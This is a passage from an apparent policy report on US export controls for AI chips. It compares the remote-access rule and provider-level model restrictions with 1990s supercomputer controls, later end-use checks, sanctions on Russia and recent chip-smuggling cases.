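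IST sees a larger shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. It warns that this shift creates trade-offs between national security and the competitiveness of American firms, which could lose customers to foreign suppliers.

Chipmakers had objected to parts of this approach before. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the government was controlling mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The remote access section partly meets that objection, since it has a size threshold and exempts recommender systems, but the license requirement for the five countries does not. Under that requirement, a Brazilian university would need a license for a single server with eight H100s.

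The Bureaucracy Times commentary *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish evidence of diversion for each of the five countries, and questions whether new licenses would accomplish more than better enforcement of the old rules. The second criticism has less force against the remote access section, because under the 2009 opinion the old rules usually didn't cover renting.

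The way the government wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to interpret and enforce the rule. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers.

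### Hosted models

A person who uses a hosted model needs only a laptop and a way to pay. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token hacking attempt with the hosted version of GLM-5.2 at about $46. Export controls on chips don't directly affect this person, who never buys, imports or rents a chip.

BIS's older opinions held that letting a foreigner use a hosted program was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows that position without ending it. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, so it might reach a Chinese company that made very heavy use of a model hosted in a foreign data center. The company would have to generate about 70 billion tokens a day with a model like DeepSeek's to occupy 757 H100s, far more than someone making a few hacking attempts would generate.

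The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. An American developer can therefore put such a model in a foreign data center without a license under that control.

Chip limits can still affect hosted models by reducing how many requests a company can serve. If Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, lost most of its chips, it would probably raise prices or ration access. But ordinary customers with large workloads would suffer before attackers, since even a tenfold price rise would raise the cost of the $46 hacking attempt to only $460.

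The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would not have helped much here either. It covered services where customers could run software they chose, so a company offering only a ready-made model would not have been covered.

### Limits set by the model's provider

Companies that host models can control use more precisely than chip sellers can. For example, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

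This arrangement resembles an export license, with Anthropic in the role of BIS. Anthropic considers what an applicant does, then decides whether to allow them to use the more dangerous abilities. Unlike an exporter, it keeps possession of the product, so it can cut off an approved customer who starts attacking hospitals.

A hosted model's provider can also consider the purpose of a request, which a chip threshold cannot do. For example, a provider that has verified a hospital's security team can help them test their own system with a working exploit for a flaw in its software, and refuse the same request from an anonymous account.

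These checks can fail if an attacker steals an approved customer's password, lies on an application or divides an attack into requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters improve.

The limits also apply only to Anthropic's own models. Open-weight models follow closed ones closely in hacking ability, so restricting a new model gives software developers perhaps half a year to fix the flaws it can find before attackers can download a comparable model. After that, an attacker banned by one company can use the open model through another company, or run it on a rented server without a provider reading the requests.

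## What happened when the United States controlled computers by end use in the 1990s?

In the late 1990s, an American company could sell a Chinese university a powerful computer without a license, but it needed a license to sell the same machine to the Chinese army. The machines were useful for forecasting the weather, designing aircraft and simulating nuclear explosions. These controls are the closest precedent for controlling AI chips by end use, and they are well documented because Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, then the General Accounting Office), examined them repeatedly.

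### Two thresholds for one country

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like today's TPP, MTOPS measured arithmetic speed but not memory speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor scored about 408 MTOPS. An H200 would score in the hundreds of millions.

In 1992 exporters needed a license for computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the limit rose to 1,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report. A January 1996 rule then divided the world into four tiers.

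| Tier | Countries | When a license was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | For almost any computer, with a presumption of denial |

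Whether an exporter needed a license to ship a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a tier 3 country, such as China or India, depended on who would use it and for what. The exporter had to find out, although GAO noted that sometimes only the government had the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones in China. Computer licenses issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the 21 months after the rule changed, companies shipped 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses.

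### Sales to weapons laboratories

Some of the unlicensed computers went to the users the rule was meant to exclude. An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, $500,000 for each of 17 violations.

McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines and identify the site as Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The United States had already refused several requests to sell Russia computers for nuclear work. It demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiations it agreed to let them be moved to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

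American officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at an army-run weapons research institute in Changsha, China. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a license. The computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

One buyer was a nuclear weapons laboratory and the other belonged to an army, so the end use was not hard to judge in either case, but the system failed to stop either sale.

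### What the 1998 law found

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in a tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies had ten days to respond. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter had to apply for a license.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that agencies allowed 828 of 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999, objected to 101 and returned nine as incomplete. The 101 exports they objected to needed licenses. Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked them. In many of these 79 cases, the exporter had not supplied enough information or had withdrawn the application.

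China accounted for 503 of the proposals and 59 of the objections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organizations because it believed they had close ties to the army. India accounted for only 39 proposals but 21 objections, mainly because of sanctions after its nuclear tests in May 1998.

Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had previously received such computers without a license. GAO took this as evidence that government review could identify suspicious buyers, while Commerce pointed out that the nine made up only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. The low figure is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only buyers that tried to buy again.

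Some exporters withdrew their applications and instead shipped computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license. Nvidia later similarly designed the H20 to fall just below the limits for AI chips.

### Who could inspect the computers

The law also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a tier 3 country, a check called post-shipment verification. In the first year, inspectors checked 104 of the 390 computers.

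| Country | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers were in China and could not be inspected. China had refused visits on grounds of sovereignty until a new arrangement in June 1998, and 105 of the computers had arrived by then. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. The United States did not make exporters obtain these certificates until February 1999.

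Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testimony to the Senate by a GAO official, sets out China's terms:

- American requests for a visit were not binding.
- A Chinese ministry, not American officials, would carry out any check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if the Chinese government invited them.
- China would decide when a visit took place and whether to allow it at all.
- No visit could take place more than six months after a computer arrived.

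Under the last condition, a buyer could leave a computer at the declared address for six months and then move it to a weapons laboratory without risking an inspection. In January 2002, a Commerce official told Congress that the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, although some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need checking. The official also said that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

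China excluded American inspectors. Britain, Germany and France did too, but they carried out the checks themselves and shared the results.

### What a visit could show

Inspectors recorded a computer's serial number and location and looked for signs of an upgrade. They asked who had remote access and why. They also considered whether the security was too strict for a commercial building, because that might suggest secret work.

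Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. But in an unfinished check, it found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Those two would be about 2 percent of the 106 computers involved in these checks. The true rate of diversion could have been much higher, because inspectors had seen only one computer in China.

The visits were useful for finding missing computers, but GAO concluded that they confirmed only where a computer was, not how its owner used it. Officials at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories said that owners could easily conceal what a computer was doing. They doubted that inspectors could tell, partly because the inspectors had no specialized training in computers. Experts could examine a machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

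A computer's performance didn't show what it was used for either. In a list of military applications that Johnson gave the Senate, simulating a nuclear blast required between 10,457 and 21,125 MTOPS, while weather forecasting required between 20,000 and 22,000. A computer used to forecast the weather during a visit could therefore have been used to simulate a nuclear blast at other times.

A license could require the buyer to accept stronger checks, such as short-notice inspections of its programs or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer reviewed computer logs. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring these conditions. The record therefore shows that ordinary visits could not verify use, but it provides little evidence of how well closer inspection would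 have worked.

### Too widely available to control?

While the inspections fell behind, the government kept raising the thresholds. The table gives the level above which a computer for a tier 3 country needed a license.

| Announced | Civilian users (MTOPS) | Military users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
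| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years, the limit rose 27-fold for civilian users and 95-fold for military users. The United States stopped treating the two groups separately in August 2000.

The government mainly argued that computers below the new limits had become too widely available to control. The president's July 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that computers in the newly freed range could still help design aircraft and develop sensors to detect submarines.

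The idea of controllability came largely from a 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study weighed the difficulty of tracking computers against what government and industry were willing to pay to do it. It considered a computer's power, size and price, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether the maker sold them directly or through dealers. It suggested that a model became uncontrollable after two years on the open market. GAO found that the study had no data to support these conclusions. For example, the study put the number of units that would be hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

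The government set the 1999 limit at 12,300 MTOPS because Intel expected computers with eight of its next Pentium processors to reach 12,251 MTOPS in July 2000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), published that November, the first eight-processor Pentium machines had gone on sale only that summer, and buyers still had to go back to the manufacturer to add a processor. GAO could not judge whether such computers were uncontrollable because export law defined neither "uncontrollable" nor "widely available."

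In February 2000, Commerce defined controllability by the volume of sales, the type of processor and how easily foreign buyers could assemble a computer, but it gave no numbers and did not define "widely available". The government's forecasts could also be wrong. It justified the 2002 limit by predicting that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available, but IT World Canada reports that GAO later found only one of ten companies had such a machine.

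GAO also objected that the government had never explained which security interests the controls should protect. Computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS had helped design the Joint Strike Fighter, an American warplane, and by May 2000 Chinese and Russian military buyers could get such computers without a license. Researchers had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the report justifying that limit discussed only 22 of them.

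Commerce replied that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since many military tasks ran well on ordinary machines. The F-22 fighter offers some support for this, since engineers designed it on a computer of only 958 MTOPS. But a 1998 Energy Department study found that faster computers could help China's nuclear program in particular, especially if a treaty banned test explosions.

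### Clusters and the end of the controls

Buyers could also avoid the limits by building a cluster, a group of ordinary computers working on one problem over a network. By 1999, clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit announced in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

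Clustering computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and much of the software was free. An Indian computer center on the Entity List advertised that it had built clusters. But clusters were harder to operate than to build, performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and could not handle problems that engineers were unable to divide into parts.

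Experts suggested controlling the equipment that linked computers, or the bandwidth between processors and memory. Officials and industry representatives considered it nearly impossible to control networking equipment because companies around the world made it cheaply. Controls on memory bandwidth would have covered traditional supercomputers, a market of about 300 machines a year, but not clusters. BIS later used both measures for AI chips.

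In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the computer controls but kept them because the 1998 law required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's requirements. By then the Bush administration had stopped restricting general-purpose processors by performance and removed most license requirements for them. It kept an end-use control, under which sellers still needed a license to supply the processors for military use in countries such as China and Russia. In December 2005, an international group of exporting countries agreed to replace MTOPS with a newer measure of speed.

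### How well does the comparison fit AI chips?

The biggest difference is in the supply of parts. American companies dominated the market for powerful computers in the 1990s too. A companion report, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), found that none of them knew of a sale they had lost to a foreign rival in a tier 3 country. But their dominance gave the government little control, because American companies also sold these computers' processors around the world, mostly without licenses.

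AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s. BIS now controls the accelerator itself, and nobody can build the equivalent of an H200 from parts bought in a shop. Only a few companies can make leading accelerators or the high-bandwidth memory they need. But China now has a stronger domestic industry. In 1998, American officials believed that computers made in China reached only about 2,500 MTOPS, barely above the lowest license threshold, whereas Huawei's Ascend 910C now has about four-fifths of the H200's arithmetic speed.

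Clusters are a more serious problem for inference than they were for nuclear simulation. Processors simulating an explosion have to exchange results constantly, but AI agents on separate machines need to exchange only short messages.

Hardware may also matter more to an AI user than it did to a weapons designer. The Energy Department found that the value of a powerful computer to a nuclear program depended heavily on data from test explosions, which few countries had. A new nuclear state could design only simple weapons, and personal computers were adequate for that. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the part that is hardest to produce and can benefit from more chips immediately.

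The United States still sets limits to fit particular products, as it did in the 1990s. AMD's MI325X, for example, only just meets the January 2026 limits. But these chips still need a license, and BIS did not defend the limits by arguing that the chips could no longer be controlled.

Inspectors would face far more hardware today. BIS approved 879,868 chips for China, more than 2,000 times the number of computers the 1998 law covered in its first year. ByteDance and Tencent alone could receive 300,000 of them. If those chips were in a few large data centers, and China admitted American inspectors, a small team could count thousands in one visit. To learn what the chips were computing, the team would also need to examine logs or software. Commerce could require such checks under a license in the 1990s, but it was not doing so by 1998.

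## How have end-use rules on other dual-use goods fared since 2000?

By 2003, the United States had stopped restricting most computers by performance, but the Commerce Department still licensed thousands of other dual-use exports each year, including thermal cameras, chemicals and machines for making chips. Many licenses allowed one use of a good and prohibited others, so officials needed a way to learn how foreign buyers were using the goods. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have also tried to keep ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons. This is harder because shops and distributors sell these electronics almost everywhere and Russia is at war.

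### Conditions that few people checked

In January 2004, GAO reported on the 26,340 dual-use licenses that Commerce had approved in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Of these, 7,680 were for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia.

Ninety-nine percent of the licenses for these countries came with conditions. Commerce had 54 standard conditions, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a machine to a wide-area network, and it could write others to fit the item. For example, a license might let the buyer use a chemical only to make medicines. A senior Commerce official said conditions settled concerns that might otherwise have led agencies to refuse an export. The case for approving those exports therefore depended on buyers obeying the conditions.

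Commerce completed post-shipment checks on 428 of the 7,680 licenses, or about 6 percent. Inspectors rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, which Commerce defined to mean that the item was at the address on the license and was being used as stated.

Many of the ratings did not establish either fact. In 62 of the favorable cases, more than one in six, no inspector had seen the item. Inspectors also carried out 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and rated 57 of those favorable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had bought thermal cameras to show to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field. The agents took the company's word for how it was using them and gave it a favorable rating.

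GAO also questioned 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia. Nine said American officials had not asked about the license conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions, because Commerce did not require exporters to pass them on in writing. One Indian company gave GAO the sales contract when asked for its license conditions.

The inspectors were mostly law enforcement agents. Of the 26 who answered a survey, over three-quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. About two-thirds still found it easy to assess conditions on computers and machine tools, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for toxic chemicals, pathogens or information systems, including software.

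Companies that failed a check faced few consequences. After 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, Commerce put 53 companies on a watch list that exporters could not see, and those companies could still receive licenses. Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a check. Commerce objected that GAO had overstated the role of the checks, and its officials said they relied more on tips from industry and information from other agencies. GAO replied that Commerce itself, in its guidance, had called the checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export.

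The 82 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many buyers cheated. Commerce aimed most of its checks at sensitive technologies and risky destinations, so the typical buyer may have behaved better than those it visited. But lenient ratings probably hid some misuse.

### A check that worked

The same audit describes a more convincing inspection. In February 2003, Commerce assembled a team of engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to check whether a buyer in China was following the license conditions for chip-making equipment. The engineers spent a day learning about the equipment and how to check compliance. They then examined it in China and concluded that the buyer had complied.

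The engineers had an advantage over ordinary inspectors because they knew what to look for and could examine the equipment itself. Their task was also easier because licenses for chip-making tools may limit how small the features on the buyer's chips can be, and an engineer can compare that limit with what the tool is set up to produce. The factories are also hard to hide or move. According to GAO, making a chip took more than 250 steps and equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

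Chinese factories also had few places to buy such tools. In 2008 the most advanced factories still depended on equipment from the United States, Europe and Japan, so a company that broke its conditions risked losing future supplies. Like a factory, a data center with thousands of accelerators is large and visible, and its owner may depend on American suppliers, but it makes no physical product for an engineer to measure.

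This was a single inspection of a buyer that turned out to be compliant. It shows that trained people could verify a condition on use, but not how often they would catch buyers who cheat.

### Approving the buyer in advance

In June 2007, the Commerce Department created the validated end-user program, which gave trusted Chinese companies a reason to cooperate with inspections. An approved company could receive specified goods without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep records, accept on-site reviews by American officials, and certify that it would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes. A chipmaker might have to track its customers' orders so that reviewers could see who was buying its chips.

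The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to approve each company. The first five they approved had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed American trade with China in 2006. Commerce hoped that handling these familiar buyers more efficiently would give its staff time to examine unfamiliar ones.

Commerce began the program before securing the inspections it depended on. In October 2007, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. When GAO reviewed the program in September 2008, Commerce had no agreement with China on inspections under the program and no final procedures for conducting them. As a stopgap, Commerce asked to make one visit under a 2004 inspection agreement, but that agreement required approved companies to get a Chinese government statement for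 their shipments, the kind of paperwork the program was supposed to remove.

Few exporters used the program at first. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved to receive chip-making equipment through it had done so. Ordinary licenses still covered about 94 percent of American exports of such equipment to China.

GAO recommended suspending the program until Commerce had an agreement and procedures. Commerce disagreed, but it reached an agreement with China in January 2009 and told GAO it had begun the on-site reviews. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much access the reviewers received. Still, the change suggests that China would accept inspections when its companies benefited from them. In the 1990s, many of the computers had arrived without licenses, and their owners gained little by letting inspectors in.

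The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since removed some of the best-known members. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended the status of Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese chipmaking subsidiaries and of Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), effective December 31, 2025. BIS expected about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. In the rule, BIS does not accuse the companies of misusing anything. A company has less reason to open its records if it can lose its privileges without breaking the rules. This weaker incentive could undermine similar programs, such as the one BIS created in 2024 for foreign data centers.

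### Cutting off Russia's arms industry

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments restricted exports that could help Russian arms manufacturers. They agreed on a list of "common high priority" (CHP) goods, which now has 50 categories in six tiers. The first tier contains the integrated circuits that Russia needs for precision-guided weapons. Other tiers include navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

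These controls depend mainly on the goods and their destination. But most of the goods also have civilian uses, and a distributor in Turkey or Hong Kong can buy them for a local factory. To stop diversion, the manufacturer has to find out who the distributor sells to, much as it would under an end-use control.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), a paper from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), estimates that the embargoes cut the EU's direct exports to Russia by 93 percent for high-priority goods and by 73 percent for all sanctioned goods, a much broader group.

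Russia's total imports fell less because other countries supplied more. The KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, began publishing a quarterly tracker of the high-priority goods in 2026. The first edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), found that the total value of these imports was down by more than half for an extended period, although Russia's expanding arms industry needed more of them. China supplied 25 to 30 percent of the goods before the war and now supplies about 75 percent.

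### Did Russia's imports recover in 2023?

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute, used Russian customs records of individual transactions and found a nearly complete recovery. The table shows average monthly imports of the high-priority goods, which then had 45 categories, and of a broader set of components that the institute considered critical to the arms industry.

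| Period | High-priority goods ($ million per month) | Broader critical components ($ million per month) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 – February 2022 | 1,040 | 3,210 |
| March – July 2022 | 565 | 1,690 |
| August – December 2022 | 1,040 | 2,410 |
| January – October 2023 | 932 | 2,290 |

Imports of high-priority goods fell by almost half when the controls began, but in 2023 they were only 10 percent below their earlier level. Imports of the broader group were still 29 percent lower.

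Even the 10 percent drop may overstate the effect, because Russia was stockpiling before the invasion. It imported an average of $1.59 billion of high-priority goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Excluding that quarter lowers the pre-control average to about $890 million a month, and imports in 2023 were about 5 percent higher than that.

The 2024 study and the 2026 trackers disagree mainly because they use different data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, and the customs records that researchers obtained unofficially have been incomplete since 2023. The trackers therefore add up what other countries report selling to Russia. Those countries have a reason to hide these sales because the United States and its allies may penalize them or their companies. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the goods in 2023, publishes no figures by product.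 Kazakhstan's latest figures are from February 2024.

Countries that don't report explain only part of the difference, because those that do have long supplied about 97 to 98 percent of Russia's total imports. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of data and found that exporting countries, probably including China and Hong Kong, reported meaningfully less than the Russian customs records showed. They concluded that their method systematically undercounts evasion. The customs records are therefore probably the better guide for 2023. No equally complete records exist for later years, and the true fall in value is probably smaller than the trackers suggest.

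Ito's figures for all sanctioned goods fall between the two. The EU's exports to Russia dropped by about $20 billion in 2022, and larger sales by China, India, Turkey and countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of the loss. In 2023, they offset almost all of a further decline. These are year-on-year changes, so much of the 2022 shortfall may have remained.

### New suppliers and old goods by new routes

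Russia can replace a German component with a Chinese one or buy the German component through a dealer in a third country. Export controls have a better chance of stopping the purchase than the replacement, because the governments that imposed them can still regulate the German manufacturer.

Ito looked for such dealing by testing whether countries that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. They did, but the link was weak. For most countries, a 1 percent rise in imports from the EU went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.04 percent in exports to Russia. For high-priority goods, the rise was larger in India and Turkey, but still under 0.1 percent. Ito concludes that Russia mostly found new suppliers.

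This method misses some Western goods, however. An American company's chip may go from a factory in Malaysia to a dealer in Hong Kong and then to Russia without entering the EU. Bilousova and colleagues used customs records that named the manufacturers, and found that companies based in countries that had imposed controls made at least 44 percent of the high-priority goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023. Only 5 percent came directly from those countries.

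A more recent breakdown supports both findings. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026), a KSE Institute presentation, attributes about 67 percent of Russia's high-priority imports to producers outside the countries with controls. About 16 percent are made in the countries with controls and reach Russia through intermediaries, and 13 percent are made elsewhere by companies from those countries. The last two shares total 29 percent, down from 39 percent in 2023.

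Many Russian weapons depend on that remaining share. By June 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service had identified about 5,800 foreign components in them, roughly 68 percent of which came from American companies. In a similar catalogue from January 2024, only 4 percent of components were Chinese. The catalogues list the parts found in the weapons but don't show how many arrive in Russia each month, and Russia may have bought some of them before 2022. But by early 2024, Ukrainian experts who took the weapons apart had found no clear evidence that Russia was replacing advanced Western parts with Chinese or Russian ones.

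Russia's arms industry also kept growing. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia could produce about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 a month at the end of 2023.

### What Russia pays for the goods

The controls have made some imports much more expensive. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the edition for the second quarter, calculate a price premium for each product:

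premium = price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay − 1

The premium Russia paid for high-priority goods from China reached about 300 percent in 2025, meaning it paid roughly four times as much as China's other customers. But across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price for most of the war. It got the most valuable categories of goods from suppliers outside China at a discount or with almost no markup.

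Both numbers are rough. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and it may buy better or more specialized products within the same trade category. The overall premium also appears to have fallen in recent months.

Because prices rose, imports fell further in quantity than in value. If Russia spends half as much and the same goods cost 50 percent more, it gets only a third as many. This partly offsets the bias from unreported trade, but nobody has good enough data to say by how much.

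A high price does not always reduce supply. Russia has increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools since the controls began, even though the premium it pays China for them settled near 300 percent in 2025. They are the only tier of controlled goods whose imports have risen. Arms factories needed the machines, and the government was willing to pay.

### Where the controls held best

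Russia had the most trouble replacing the chips in the first tier, which only a few manufacturers make. Before the war, it bought about $20 million of them a month from the Netherlands alone. Hong Kong then became its main source, but according to Risinger and colleagues, shipments from there barely made up for the loss of the Dutch supply. Many more countries could supply bearings and optical parts, and Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Its imports of those goods have probably declined little.

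Threats against banks also worked, at least for one route. Russia typically bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of one tier of electronic goods from India in 2023, but $69 million in June 2024. In December 2023, the US had gained the power to sanction foreign banks over such trade, and in July 2024 its deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned Indian banks about financing it. The trade peaked at $137 million in August and fell to $7 million in September. Exporters couldn't easily do business without a bank, so the threat could work without inspectors finding any components.

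Physical checks remain a weak point. The Commerce Department's inspector general found shortcomings in how BIS identifies and selects high-risk shipments for checks meant to stop restricted goods from reaching Russia and Belarus (Commerce OIG, 2026).

Small shipments make this work difficult. Shkurenko describes a German case in which the authorities made arrests in 2026 for 16,000 deliveries to 24 Russian defense companies, worth €30 million in total, or less than €2,000 each on average. In another case, end-use certificates that falsely named buyers in Turkey helped an Estonian company conceal its exports of gas generators and propulsion systems to Russian military users.

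### Reducing volume is easier than denying access

GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) concludes that export controls made it harder for Russia to get critical technology but did not completely stop it from doing so. GAO also recommended that US agencies set targets for measuring success. The choice of target matters because a control can greatly reduce a country's imports of a good without stopping the most determined buyer from getting what it needs.

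Suppose a country used to import V units of a good and a control stops a share c of them. The control denies a user the quantity it needs, q, only if:

(1 − c) × V < q

If a missile factory needs 5 percent of what its country used to import and can outbid everyone else, the control has to stop more than 95 percent of those imports before the factory runs short. Until then, civilian buyers bear the loss. This may be why Russian missile production could double while the country's reported imports of high-priority goods fell.

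By the same reasoning, controls would do more to prevent harmful uses of AI that need many chips than those that need few. Suppose a group tries to get 10,000 H200s illegally and controls stop 90 percent of them. The remaining 1,000 are only a fifth of what it would need to run 100,000 agents at once. But running Kimi K3 to attack a company's network takes sixteen chips, so the group could run it for that purpose on more than 60 sets of servers at once.

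Price has a similarly uneven effect. If smugglers charged four times the normal price, as Chinese suppliers of high-priority goods do, sixteen H200s would cost about $1.9 million and 5,000 would cost $600 million. A criminal gang that needed sixteen might rent them instead. Buying 5,000 would be a serious expense for a company, but a large state could afford it.

Small leaks are more serious for AI chips than for missile parts because a chip can run for years. A missile destroys its electronics when it explodes, so Russia has to keep importing replacements, and a control that slows those imports also slows the attacks. If 1,000 H200s get past the controls each year and each lasts five years, the buyer eventually has 5,000 working chips. That is enough to run 100,000 agents, which the first year's shipment could not support.

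## How are AI chips diverted, and how many?

In most known cases of AI chip smuggling, a company outside China buys the chips openly and then sends them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China. The true number could be less than half that or more than twice as high. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies have bought through foreign subsidiaries and used abroad.

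### How chips leave legal trade

The most common route is resale through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

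Some shippers lie to customs about what they are shipping. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were bound for another place in Asia. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from the United States.

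A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia and use them remotely. The sale needs a US license, but nobody has to hide the servers or bring them into China.

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calculates that these listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data unreliable.

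### What prosecutors have alleged

The US government has charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American hardware company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the general manager of its Taiwan office and a third man with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and allegedly went through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself. When the Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two of the men had been arrested and the third was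 a fugitive.

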